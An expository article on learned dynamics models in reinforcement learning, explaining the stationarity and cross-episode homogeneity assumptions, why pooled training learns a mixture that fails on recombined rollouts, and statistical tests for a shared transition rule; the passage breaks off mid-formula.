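# Stationarity in learned dynamics models: when a transition rule shared across episodes fails on recombined rollouts

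## Learned dynamics models and the rollouts they produce

A learned dynamics model, or world model, predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far and the action an agent is about to take. It learns from recorded experience, whereas older models used equations written by engineers. Robot controllers use such models to compare movements before making one, and game-playing agents practise inside them. The recordings usually come as many separate episodes, and fitting one model to all of them relies on the stationarity assumption, which is that the same rule governed every episode.

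Here, "world model" means only a dynamics model, though the term is often used more broadly. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists video generators, learned simulators and models that output actions among the things called world models. Control engineers have long fitted dynamics models to data, a practice they call system identification. For a system that obeys s′ = As + Ba + noise, the engineer records some runs and finds the matrices A and B by least squares. Neural networks have since replaced the matrices, but the procedure of recording runs and fitting a model to them has changed much less.

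### States, observations and histories

A robot arm pushes a block around a table under a camera. The *state*, s, describes the positions, angles and speeds of the arm and the block at one moment, in enough detail that earlier information would not improve a forecast. The *action*, a, is the command sent to the arm. The *transition rule*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the arm takes action a in state s. The rule uses probabilities because the same push can have slightly different results. T has no index for the time step or the episode because the rule is assumed to be stationary, meaning that it is the same at every step of every episode.

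If the model could see s at every step, the present would be enough. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, starts from this case, which the literature calls a Markov decision process. But a camera rarely delivers the state. A single frame shows where the block is and not how fast it is sliding, and the arm may hide a corner of it. What the model receives is an *observation*, o, and to make up for what one observation leaves out it also receives the *history*:

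hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

When a single frame doesn't show the full physical state, the setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Earlier frames can supply some of the missing information. Two consecutive frames show an object's speed, and a frame from before an arm blocked the view shows the corner that is now hidden. Zhu points out that the history can help even when the physical state is fully visible, because past transitions give some indication of the kind of environment. For example, a block that slid far after a light push will probably slide far again.

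Zhu also writes out what a perfect predictor would do with a history. For a single environment, the probability of the next observation is

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σ p(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · p(sₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where the sum runs over all present and next states. It reads most easily from right to left. The history makes some present states more likely than others, the transition rule carries each of them forward under the action, and the camera turns the resulting state into a picture. A neural network need not perform any of these steps separately. It can learn the left-hand side in one piece, and then what it holds is the transition rule blended with a guess about the hidden state. The guess depends on which situations were common in the training data, so a wrong prediction does not by itself tell anyone whether the rule or the guess was at fault.

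In practice, models use only the recent part of the history. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) limits its robot model's attention to the last eight time steps. The Minecraft model in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) has a context of 9.6 seconds.

### Training on single steps

A *trajectory*, or episode, is one recorded run of observations and actions from start to end. The *behaviour policy* is the rule used to choose those actions, perhaps by a script, an earlier controller or a person with a joystick. Large datasets mix many behaviour policies. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) allow the behaviour to be near-expert or merely exploratory, provided the recordings cover the environment's dynamics well enough.

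Training begins by cutting the episodes up. Every step yields one example, (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), made of the history so far, the action, and the observation that followed. A thousand episodes of a hundred steps become a hundred thousand examples in a single pile. In the plainest version the training algorithm draws from that pile at random, with no regard to which episode an example came from, and adjusts the model f so as to minimise the average one-step error:

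(1/N) Σ ‖f(hₜ, aₜ) − oₜ₊₁‖²

where the sum covers all N examples. Some models output a probability distribution instead of a single guess; these maximise the log probability of the observation that followed, which does the same job. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, use the barest form, in which each example is a triplet of one frame, one action and the next frame. At every step the model starts from the recorded past, even if its own prediction a moment earlier would have been different. Practitioners call this teacher forcing.

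For each history and action, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the observations that followed that pair in the recordings. If a pair never occurs in the recordings, the objective does not directly constrain the prediction, and the model's output depends on how the network generalises from other examples.

### Rolling the model forward

One step of foresight is seldom enough, so to look further the program feeds the model its own output. It starts from a real history, supplies a first action and gets back a predicted observation. It appends both to the history, as though the camera had delivered the prediction, then supplies the next action, and so on. For a model that takes a single encoded frame z as its input, the whole procedure fits on one line:

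ẑ₁ = z₁, and then ẑₜ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ, aₜ)

The result is a *rollout*. Oh uses "trajectory" for what happened in the real environment and "rollout" for what a model predicted. The distinction is useful because the two have the same format and are easy to confuse. The model receives no real observations after the start, so each error becomes part of the input to the next prediction. Many models also draw a random sample at each step, so two rollouts with the same start and the same actions can end differently.

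Some developers include rollouts in training. Zholus and colleagues take half of their loss from one-step predictions and half from rollouts in which the model sees only the first few encoded frames and the full list of recorded actions. The length of these rollouts mattered. With two steps, a 300-million-parameter model was better at reaching around an obstacle than a one-billion-parameter model. With ten steps and sharper images, performance on the same task rose predictably with training compute. The rollout loss still uses the recorded footage as its target, so the actions in these rollouts are still the recorded ones.

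### Choosing actions by comparing predicted futures

An agent uses rollouts to find out which actions are worth taking. Maes and colleagues do this by direct search. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as the block in its target position, and an encoder turns the current picture and the goal picture into vectors. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, rolls the model forward under each, and scores each by the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the goal vector. It keeps the best sequences, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats. This is the cross-entropy method. The agent carries out only the first few actions of the winning sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again. This replanning, called model predictive control, limits the damage from bad long-range predictions. Their model has only 15 million parameters, and a full search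 takes under a second.

Because the model is differentiable, a planner can also improve a single action sequence by gradient descent on the predicted distance to the goal, instead of sampling sequences at random. Agrawal and colleagues study this variant.

Running a new search for every decision takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to train a policy on imagined experience and then let it act directly. Oh presents David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 system as an early milestone. They trained an image compressor, then a predictor of the compressed images, and finally a small controller that could be trained on the predictor's rollouts. Hafner and colleagues use a similar approach at far greater scale in Dreamer 4, their Minecraft agent. Each imagined rollout starts from a stretch of recorded human play. The policy then picks actions, the model predicts their results, and a learned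 reward function scores the outcome. Training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Each rollout therefore combines recorded play with actions that the human player may never have taken at that point.

### What the models look like in 2026

Current models fall roughly into two families, according to what they predict. Latent predictors, of which the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is the best-known design, use an encoder to compress each frame into a vector or a grid of vectors, then predict the next encoding instead of the next frame. If the encoder maps every frame to the same vector, prediction becomes perfect but useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second loss term that forces the encodings to spread out, while Zholus and colleagues take a finished encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, from earlier work and leave it unchanged while the predictor trains. Their predictor,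 the largest JEPA predictor so far at 8 billion parameters, is a single model for 2.87 million episodes pooled from 23 datasets and 12 robot platforms. It receives labels for the type of robot and the camera view, and has to infer any other differences between episodes from recent frames, actions and arm readings. When planning towards a single goal image on a real arm, it succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts.

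Generative video models produce frames that a person can watch. Dreamer 4 is one of them, but it too predicts compressed frames and decodes them afterwards, so the boundary between the families is not sharp. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play. A person who tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, could complete 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The policy that practised inside Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of hour-long games, but it was the first agent to find any after learning purely from recordings. The newest large example is the simulator that Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in *Genie 4*, which generates an interactive world in real time, with sound. Generating detailed frames makes planning slower. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that choosing one action takes about 16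 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier latent robot model, and about 4 minutes with a comparable planner that generates pixels.

### Actions taken and actions imagined

Planning and imagined practice both rely on predictions that the model's training never scored. Standard tests do not score these predictions either. For example, Zholus and colleagues measure their model's error nine steps ahead on unseen scenes, but under the recorded actions. Still, they find that this error strongly predicts planning success, which is good evidence that what a model learns from recorded actions often carries over to other actions.

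A learned model that is accurate on recorded data does not always predict the results of plans accurately. Agrawal and colleagues ran plans in a maze simulator and compared the true final distance to the goal with the distance the model had predicted. The two almost agreed for the cross-entropy method. For gradient descent, the predicted distance kept falling as the search went on, but the true distance did not. Gradient descent had found action sequences that worked only inside the model. Both planners used a learned model of the maze, so a user could not have determined from a low prediction error on recorded data which of the two plans to believe.

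*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) distinguishes P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ), which describes what is likely while the behaviour policy chooses the actions, from P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, do(aₜ = a′)), which describes what would happen if someone imposed the action a′. A planner needs the second. A model trained on recordings can estimate it under two conditions. The recordings must contain that action for the given model input, and, given the input, the choice of action must carry no further information about how things would have turned out. An operator who pushes harder because the block feels heavy breaks the second condition, since the recorded push then carries information about the block's weight that a planner's push does not.

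A low training loss guarantees neither condition, since it measures accuracy only on the actions taken in the recorded episodes. The planner needs predictions for actions that nobody took from that point. What must hold across the episodes for accuracy on the recorded actions to carry over to the untried ones?

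## What it means for a transition rule to be stationary

For a transition rule to be stationary, an action must at the least have the same effect in the episode where a planner simulates it as in the episodes where somebody tried it. Suppose operators pushed the block hard from the left edge of the table in many runs of the robot arm, but not in run 12. A model can predict the effect of that push in run 12 only from the other runs, and the prediction will be right only if the block and the table would have responded the same way in run 12. The stationarity assumption is that the rule stays the same both across the steps within an episode and across different episodes, and either condition can fail without the other.

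### Constant over time, constant across episodes

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning*, write pᵢₜ(s′ | a, s) for the probability that subject i moves to state s′ after receiving action a in state s at time t. Each subject contributes one trajectory, so i also numbers the episodes. *Stationarity over time* means that pᵢₜ does not depend on t, and *homogeneity across episodes* means that it does not depend on i. When both hold, a single rule T(s′ | s, a), the *shared rule*, describes every transition.

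Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, express stationarity over time as an equation:

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Aₜ, εₜ)

Here F is a fixed function and εₜ is random noise, drawn from the same distribution at every step and independent of everything earlier. Two identical pushes differ only in the noise. Li and colleagues relax the assumption by replacing F with Fₜ, which may change from step to step.

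The equation also expresses the Markov property, since nothing earlier than Sₜ appears in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that property as a statement about what information the state contains. The property is separate from stationarity. A process that follows Fₜ is Markov even though its rule changes with time, and a process with a fixed rule that depends on the last two positions is not Markov in the last position alone.

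*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "stationarity" within a trajectory and "consistency" between trajectories for agents that receive observations instead of states. In its environments, two moments of one trajectory are equivalent if the last k observations and actions match, and stationarity requires equivalent moments to have the same probabilities for what comes next. Consistency requires different trajectories to follow the same rule at corresponding times.

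The two conditions give four combinations. In the table, c is the distance that a block moves per unit of push.

| | Same rule at every step | Rule changes during the episode |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in every episode** | s′ = s + c·a. Every run uses the same block on a dry table. | s′ = s + cₜ·a. The table starts wet and dries on the same schedule in every run. |
| **Different between episodes** | s′ = s + cᵢ·a. Each run has a block of its own weight. | s′ = s + cᵢₜ·a. Each run has its own block, and its table dries at its own pace. |

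Only the top left cell has a shared rule. Real data can also move between cells. In an example from Hu and colleagues, COVID-19 probably spread more slowly among the people vaccinated first, and this difference disappeared once everyone else was vaccinated. A change doesn't have to happen at a set time. Wang and colleagues point out that an event within the trajectory can trigger it, such as a rubber pad coming off the gripper.

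### Stationary policies and stationary distributions

A policy can also be called stationary, meaning that it chooses actions by applying the same function to the current state at every step. The policy describes the agent, whereas the transition rule describes the environment. If the transition rule and the reward are both stationary, some stationary policy does at least as well as any policy that uses the history. But a stationary rule doesn't imply a stationary policy, or the reverse. An operator who gets better with practice has a changing policy even though the table stays the same, and a script that always pushes at the same speed is a stationary policy even while the table dries.

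The distribution of states can also drift under a constant rule. Suppose s′ = s + c·a, with c fixed at 2 centimetres, and an operator always pushes one unit to the right. Blocks that start near the zero mark are near 2 centimetres after one step and near 20 centimetres after ten. The distribution of positions shifts at every step, but a push of one unit always adds 2 centimetres. Li and colleagues explicitly allow both the distribution of states and the behaviour policy to vary over time without any change in F.

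Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, use "stationarity" for a condition on exactly that distribution, p(z) = p(z′). The hidden variables z behind one observation must have the same distribution as the variables z′ behind a later one. Klindt and colleagues ask when LeJEPA, a method for training encoders, recovers the true hidden variables, and they prove that it does so in a world that follows

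z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where z and the noise η each have a standard normal distribution, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of z persists. The variance of each component of z′ is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, whatever ρ is. Their world keeps ρ fixed, but somebody could switch it from 0.9 to 0.1 halfway through every episode and p(z) = p(z′) would still hold. For a variable that now stands at 2, the best forecast would drop from 1.8 to 0.2. So the distribution can stay constant while the rule changes, just as the rule can stay constant while the distribution drifts.

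Their experiment on a simulated two-joint arm shows why the distribution matters in its own right. Joint angles sampled from the equation above linearly accounted for up to 95% of the variance in the encoder's output, but angles recorded over 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on the same arm never accounted for more than 50%. The experiment does not isolate one cause, because the recorded angles broke several of the theory's assumptions at once. For example, they were not normally distributed, and one joint's angle persisted more than the other's. The arm's mechanics stayed the same throughout, so the problem lay in which states the policy had visited, although someone who saw only the poor result might suspect a changing transition rule.

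### Four hard cases

Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both consider stationarity plausible for online video games and doubtful for mobile health. Individual cases are harder to classify, because whether the transition rule is stationary depends on what counts as the state.

As the arm's battery runs down, the same command moves the block less far. If the state includes the charge, one fixed rule can cover the whole run, describing how much charge each command uses and how the force of the push depends on the command and the charge together. If the state leaves the charge out, the rule needs a time index to account for the weakening pushes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) separates passive non-stationarity, which comes from outside (such as a cold workshop weakening the battery), from active non-stationarity, which the agent's own past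 actions cause (such as hard driving draining it). The two can occur together. Active change is harder for a planner to handle because, if the operators in the recorded data drove the arm gently, a model can learn how quickly the pushes usually fade and then be wrong about a plan full of hard pushes.

Both groups take their data from the Intern Health Study, which sends phone messages to first-year doctors in the United States to encourage exercise and sleep. The state consists of mood, sleep and step counts, and the action is whether to send a message. Li and colleagues warn that the doctors may habituate so much that a message that once helped does harm. As with the battery, past actions cause the change, but habituation can't be measured directly. The number of recent messages could serve as a proxy, but two doctors with the same number may still respond differently. Hu and colleagues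 expect such differences between people with different specialties, shifts and workloads. In that case, both homogeneity across doctors and stationarity over time fail.

When every episode has a new game level, one transition rule can cover all the levels if the model receives the whole map, since walls stop the player everywhere. If the model receives only the view down a corridor, the same step around the same-looking corner can lead to treasure in one episode and a dead end in another. If the same generator produced every level and, for example, half of all such corners hide treasure, a model that gives treasure a probability of one half is right about the generator but wrong about each particular level, where the corner either hides treasure or does not. Determining what would have happened in a recorded episode if the player had turned the corner requires the rule for that episode's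 level, which the index i in pᵢₜ identifies.

**An opponent who learns.** *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on learning with several agents, writes the full transition rule as T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), with every agent's action in it. This rule may never change. But an agent that sees only its own action faces a different one, which for two players is

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · π₂(a₂ | s)

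where the sum runs over the opponent's actions and π₂ is the opponent's policy. A new π₂ means a new T₁. Against someone who always plays rock, paper always wins. Once that opponent has learned to play scissors, paper always loses, although the rules of the game are the same as before. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls what one agent faces its "perspective environment", and notes that an unchanged policy can earn a different return there even if the objective environment is static.

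An opponent with a fixed policy leaves the transition rule stationary because it is effectively part of the environment, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. If opponents learn, and each update depends only on the current policies and the latest episode played under them, the policies form a Markov chain. Adding the policies to the state would therefore make the rule constant again, though a player can rarely inspect an opponent's policy. If an opponent updates only between episodes, the rule is stationary within each episode but not homogeneous across episodes.

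### Can any process be made stationary?

In all four cases, a richer state turned a changing rule into a constant one. A defender of the assumption could do this every time. If the state includes the clock, so that s̃ = (s, t), the rule "look up t, then apply Tₜ" never changes. Adding the episode number removes differences between episodes in the same way. If the state is the entire history, including earlier episodes, almost any process has one fixed rule, which assigns probabilities to the next observation for each possible past. Wang and colleagues use a version of this device when they fit their processes into the standard POMDP format by treating the whole history as a hidden state. If some choice of state always makes the assumption true, the assumption seems to have no empirical content.

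The reply is that the assumption has content once the model's input is fixed. Let φ be the map from the full history h to whatever the model receives, such as a single frame, or the last eight steps in the case of Zholus and colleagues' robot model. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives the condition under which these inputs obey a transition rule of their own. Leaving out rewards, it is

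P(s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | h̃, a) whenever φ(h) = φ(h̃)

where s′ is the next input. Any two histories that look the same to the model must have the same probabilities for what follows each action. Applied to a set of recordings, this covers histories from different steps and from different episodes. It can be false, and data can count against it, which is what makes statistical tests of stationarity possible.

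A rule can also be stationary for one model and not for another with the same training data. In Wang and colleagues' non-consistent environments, each observation is the fractional part of a weighted sum of the previous few, and the first observation of the episode determines the weights. There are eight different rules for a model that receives only those previous few observations, but only one for a model that also remembers the first. Learning to remember it is hard, however. With two standard learning algorithms, agents did worse in these environments than in ones where the weights changed on a timetable. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the agents also had to keep track of the first observation.

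A richer input also leaves fewer examples to pool. In a thousand hundred-step episodes, a single shared rule has all 100,000 examples to learn from. A separate rule for each time step has 1,000. A separate rule for each episode has 100, or none if the episode has yet to start, and a separate rule for every step of every episode has one. If the state is the whole history, then in Hutter's words "no history ever repeats". His earlier paper *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) calls this choice of state "always sufficient but not very useful", because the environment is so hard to learn as a function of complete histories.

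In the worst case, a learner needs more episodes when the transition rule may differ at each step of an episode. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how many it needs to find a policy within ε of the best total reward, given S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The minimum grows as H²SA/ε² if the rule is the same at every step, and as H³SA/ε² if it may differ. For hundred-step episodes, the second number is a hundred times the first, constants aside.

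Their proof shows where the extra factor comes from. The agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. After that, one action in one state slightly raises the chance of reaching the reward, but only at one step. Trying the action at step 40 gives no information about step 41, so the learner has to test each step separately. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the additional factor of H is also unavoidable when learning from recorded data. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) explains that the corresponding penalty in online learning arises because a rule that varies by step has H times as many unknowns.

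These bounds are for the worst case, in which the rules at neighbouring steps may have nothing in common. If a table dries slowly, a neural network that takes the time step as an input can use what happened at step 40 to predict step 41, and it will need far less data than the bounds suggest. But it then relies on neighbouring steps having similar rules, which is a weaker form of stationarity and can also be false.

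Some additions to the input are well worth making, such as a second frame that shows an object's speed. Hutter (2009) proposes choosing between inputs by the length of the code needed to record the data. Finer distinctions shorten the code by making outcomes easier to predict, but each additional frequency that the learner must estimate from n examples lengthens it by about ½ log n bits.

A learner can sometimes make good decisions without a shared transition rule. Hutter (2014) showed that it can merge histories with different futures and still find a nearly optimal policy, as long as the best achievable value of each action is about the same across the merged histories. For example, the best push may be the same for a heavy block and a light one, even though they slide different distances. Knowing that push is enough for a controller with one fixed task, but a world model has to predict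 how far each block slides, because the next user may have a different goal.

A trained network with fixed parameters is a single function, so it gives the same prediction, or the same probabilities, for the same input and action in every episode. This is true even if its training data came from a thousand different tables, so it is not evidence that the tables were alike. The function can still be wrong in some episodes. If a certain push moves light blocks 4 centimetres and heavy blocks 2, and the input does not reveal the weight, no setting of the parameters will predict the correct distance for both.

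## Why pooling episodes requires a shared rule

Developers often fit one network to thousands of episodes and expect it to predict each one accurately. They also expect it to predict a *recombined rollout*, which starts from a history in one episode and continues with actions that did not come after that history in the data. Four premises together justify that expectation.

1. Given the model's input and the action, nothing else that varies over time or between episodes affects the next state, apart from fresh noise that always has the same distribution.
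2. Given the input, the recorded action carries no information about causes that the input omits, including the noise.
3. The training data cover the combinations of history and action that the rollout will need, or the model extends correctly to the missing ones.
4. The trained network has learned the resulting probabilities, including how they depend on the action, accurately enough to take its own predictions as input.

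If all four hold, the model predicts any recombined rollout, meaning that it gives each possible continuation close to its true probability.

The hard push that nobody tried in run 12 shows how the conclusion follows. By premise 1, the next state is F(h, a, ε), with the same function F in every run. By premise 2, the noise ε has the same distribution whether an operator chose the hard push or a planner imposed it. The results of hard pushes after similar histories in other runs therefore give the right probabilities for run 12. By premise 3, the data contain such pushes, or the network can work out their results from related ones. By premise 4, the network has learned these results.

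For a longer rollout, the model multiplies one-step probabilities. Starting from a history h₀ and following k actions,

p(o₁, …, oₖ | h₀, a₀, …, aₖ₋₁) = p(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · p(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · … · p(oₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)

where each new history is the previous one with an action and an observation added. No factor on the right mentions an episode number. This lets the model take the first factor from what it learned in one run and the next factor from another. If the two runs obeyed different rules, the product may describe a sequence of events that neither run could have produced.

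The premises need different remedies when they fail. Premises 1 and 2 are about the environment and how people recorded it, premise 3 is about the dataset, and premise 4 is about the network, which is the only one of these that a longer training run can improve. Suppose an operator sees a colleague about to lean on the table and pushes harder to compensate. Premise 2 then fails even though the table obeys the same rule in every run, and a perfectly trained network will still misjudge what hard pushes do.

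The four premises are sufficient but not necessary for correct predictions. If heavy and light blocks respond alike to gentle pushes, a model that cannot distinguish them will still correctly predict the outcome of every plan made only of gentle pushes.

### The mixture that a pooled model learns

Suppose now that premise 1 fails. Let c stand for whatever the input omits that affects the next state, such as a block's weight or how wet the table is, and let T_c(s′ | h, a) be the transition rule for a given c. A model trained to maximise log probability does best by matching the frequencies in the data. For each history and action, it should give each next state the share of recorded cases in which that state followed. Those cases came from different values of c, so the best fit is

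p(s′ | h, a) = Σ p(c | h, a) · T_c(s′ | h, a)

where the sum runs over c. The weight p(c | h, a) is the fraction of cases with that history and action in which the hidden quantity was c. A model trained on squared error learns the average of this mixture.

By Bayes' rule, the weights are proportional to p(c | h) · π(a | h, c), where π is the behaviour policy. When premise 2 holds, the operators' choices do not depend on c given the history, so the second factor is the same for every c and the weights reduce to p(c | h). If a driver could see the cart's load and pushed accordingly, the weights would still depend on the action.

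Even with the right weights, the mixture describes a population of episodes, while each episode has its own value of c and follows its own T_c. The mixture is guaranteed to match an episode's rule only if all the T_c with positive weight are the same, or if the history leaves just one possible value of c. More data and a larger network will bring the model closer to the mixture, because the mixture minimises the training loss.

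A cart on a straight track is the simplest numerical example. Each push moves the cart 2 metres in the half of the recorded episodes where it is empty, and 1 metre in the half where it is loaded. The load never changes during an episode, and the model receives only the cart's current position. Premise 2 holds because the operators push without regard to the load. If the recordings also include pushes from every position and the network has learned their frequencies exactly, premises 3 and 4 hold too, and only premise 1 fails.

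A model trained on squared error predicts that a push moves the cart 1.5 metres, which is the correct average but wrong in every episode. A model that outputs probabilities assigns one half each to 1 metre and 2 metres, which is the best possible prediction for a single push from a randomly chosen episode when the load is unknown.

The probabilistic model goes wrong over ten pushes. The true total is 10 metres if the cart is loaded and 20 if it is empty. But the model draws the distance of each push independently, 1 metre or 2 with equal probability, as if someone might load or unload the cart before every push. Its rollout reaches 20 metres only if all ten draws are 2, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001.

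| Total after ten pushes | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 11 or 12 metres | 0 | 0.054 |
| 13 to 17 metres | 0 | 0.891 |
| 18 or 19 metres | 0 | 0.054 |
| 20 metres | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Both distributions have a mean of 15 metres, so comparing average distances would not reveal the error. A planner using the model could still make a serious mistake. If the track ends 18 metres from the start, the model predicts about a 5% chance that ten pushes will send the cart off the end, but the true chance is 50%. If the goal is to stop between 13 and 17 metres, the model predicts success in 89% of attempts, but every attempt will fail.

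Testing the model one step at a time on new episodes would not expose the error either. Suppose a second cart's load is redrawn at random before every push. If its recordings were cut into single steps and shuffled, they would look just like the first cart's, yet the model's column in the table would be correct for the second cart. The two carts differ only in which pushes occur together in an episode, and shuffling single steps discards that information.

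A model that also takes the previous push as input would do much better. Its first push is still a coin toss, but if the cart moves 2 metres, that move identifies it as empty. Every later push then moves it 2 metres, so the model correctly gives totals of 10 and 20 metres a probability of one half each. The mixture is therefore a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about the load, and the memoryless model goes wrong because it draws from the mixture again at every step.

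### What a shared rule makes possible

When episodes share a transition rule, a learner can pool them and use what happened in one to predict the results of actions that weren't taken in another. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this helps by comparing learned models with experience replay, in which an agent stores the transitions it has observed and trains on them repeatedly. The stored transitions are accurate but include only actions that were taken. A learned model can also predict the results of untried actions, though its predictions may be wrong.

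The agents in both conditions learned a value function, which estimates the total future reward after each action. Young and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with a fixed reward function, a model can add to the generalisation a value function already provides. Their comparison starts from a list of transition rules that might be true, each with its optimal value function. A learner with a model rules out every transition rule that contradicts a recorded transition. A learner without one can only rule out value functions that violate the Bellman equation on those transitions. This equation requires an action's value to equal the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. The learner with a model never has more value functions left, and sometimes has fewer. The advantage disappears if the list contains every possible mapping from states and actions to next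 states, because one transition then gives no information about any other.

This argument depends on the episodes sharing a rule, because each rule on the list has to fit all the recorded transitions. The cart recordings would eliminate every rule on the list, because a deterministic rule can't give both a 1-metre and a 2-metre move from the same position.

Young and colleagues' first experiment used mazes on a three-by-three grid, with the goal in one corner. The walls differed between episodes, but the input included the full layout, so one rule covered every maze. All the training sets contained every possible transition in one-wall mazes, but they differed in how much they included from the two-wall mazes used for testing. An agent failed if, in any cell of a test maze, most of its 30 training runs learned the wrong action.

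| Two-wall transitions in the training data | Experience replay | Model, one-step rollouts | Model, ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only those along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only those from the cell furthest from the goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows the benefit of recombination most clearly. In one two-wall maze, the path to the goal runs right from the bottom middle cell, and the data for that cell contained only that action. In every one-wall maze, moving up from that cell is better than moving right. Young and colleagues expected the replay agent to wrongly apply that preference in the two-wall maze, and the agent did fail there. The model had learned from the one-wall mazes that walls block movement and empty cells do not, so it could predict the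 effects of actions missing from the data. It predicted the agent's position almost perfectly throughout the test mazes, although it was an ordinary feedforward network with no built-in knowledge of walls.

In the last row, the model failed because its rollouts began only from recorded states, none of which came from a two-wall maze. Young and colleagues note that an agent that used the model to plan at test time could have started its rollouts in the new maze.

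The advantage carried over to larger tasks in which the agents gathered their own data. In randomly generated mazes, and in a grid where the agent had to switch on a set of buttons, the feedforward model beat replay once the task was complex enough. Its lead was larger when the agents had 100,000 steps of experience than when they had a million. A step into an empty cell has the same effect here whatever the rest of the grid looks like, so the model can generalise across layouts.

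In an open grid that represented each location by a separate symbol, the model did worse than replay as the grid grew. The rule was stationary there too, but learning the result of a move from one cell didn't help the model predict a move from another, so it could at best memorise what the replay buffer already held. Pooling is therefore worthwhile only if the shared rule also has some regularity that the network can learn, as premise 3 requires for combinations outside the data.

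An agent's rewards are an imperfect measure of whether its model predicts correctly. In a third task, PanFlute, the agent had to activate the ends of several pipes at the same time, and some learned models produced better agents than the environment's true rule did. These models wrongly predicted some reward when most but not all of the pipe ends were active, which guided the agent toward activating all of them. On the nine-pipe version, a model from midway through training produced a good agent fastest. Premise 4 was false in these cases, and this helped the agents learn.

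### Testing recorded episodes for a shared rule

Since the benefits depend on premise 1, it is worth testing it before training. For small sets of states, statisticians have had the tools since the 1950s. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived chi-square and likelihood-ratio tests of whether a chain's transition probabilities stay constant over time. Ku, Kupperman and Kullback (1962) included a test of whether several recorded runs of a chain are homogeneous. A chi-square test compares the count of each outcome with the count that a single shared rule would lead one to expect:

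χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a dataset has 20 episodes of the cart, ten empty and ten loaded, with ten pushes in each. A chi-squared test of homogeneity compares the counts of 1-metre and 2-metre moves in each episode with the counts expected under a shared rule, which are five of each. An empty cart makes ten 2-metre moves and no 1-metre moves, so its episode adds 25/5 + 25/5 = 10 to the chi-squared statistic. A loaded cart does the reverse and also adds 10, so the total is 200. If the episodes shared a rule, the total would average 19 and would exceed 30 only about once in twenty datasets.

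A test for stationarity over time counts the moves at each step instead. At every step ten carts move 2 metres and ten move 1 metre, exactly as a constant rule would predict, so the statistic is zero. The same recordings fail the other test badly, and anyone who checked only for change over time would wrongly conclude that pooling was safe.

Anderson and Goodman also gave tests of a chain's order, the number of past states that help predict the next one. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a test of whether recorded decisions satisfy the Markov property, without assuming a particular form for the data's distribution. Such a test can detect a hidden difference between episodes. In the cart data, the last push predicts the next one perfectly even when the position is known, so position alone does not satisfy the Markov property. But as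 *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, this line of work assumes stationarity over time. If that assumption is also in doubt, a rejection may not show which part of premise 1 has failed.

Chi-square tests require repeated visits to the same state, or at least to the same category of states, and camera images almost never repeat. Li and colleagues get around this by testing the optimal Q-function, which is simpler because each Q-value is a single number, while the next state may have hundreds of dimensions. For each state and action, the Q-function gives the expected discounted total of future rewards if the agent takes that action and then behaves optimally.

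Their test takes each candidate change point u in a record of T steps and estimates the Q-function twice, from the data before u and from the data after it. It then computes

max over u of [√(u(T − u)) / T] · average |Q̂_before(a, s) − Q̂_after(a, s)|

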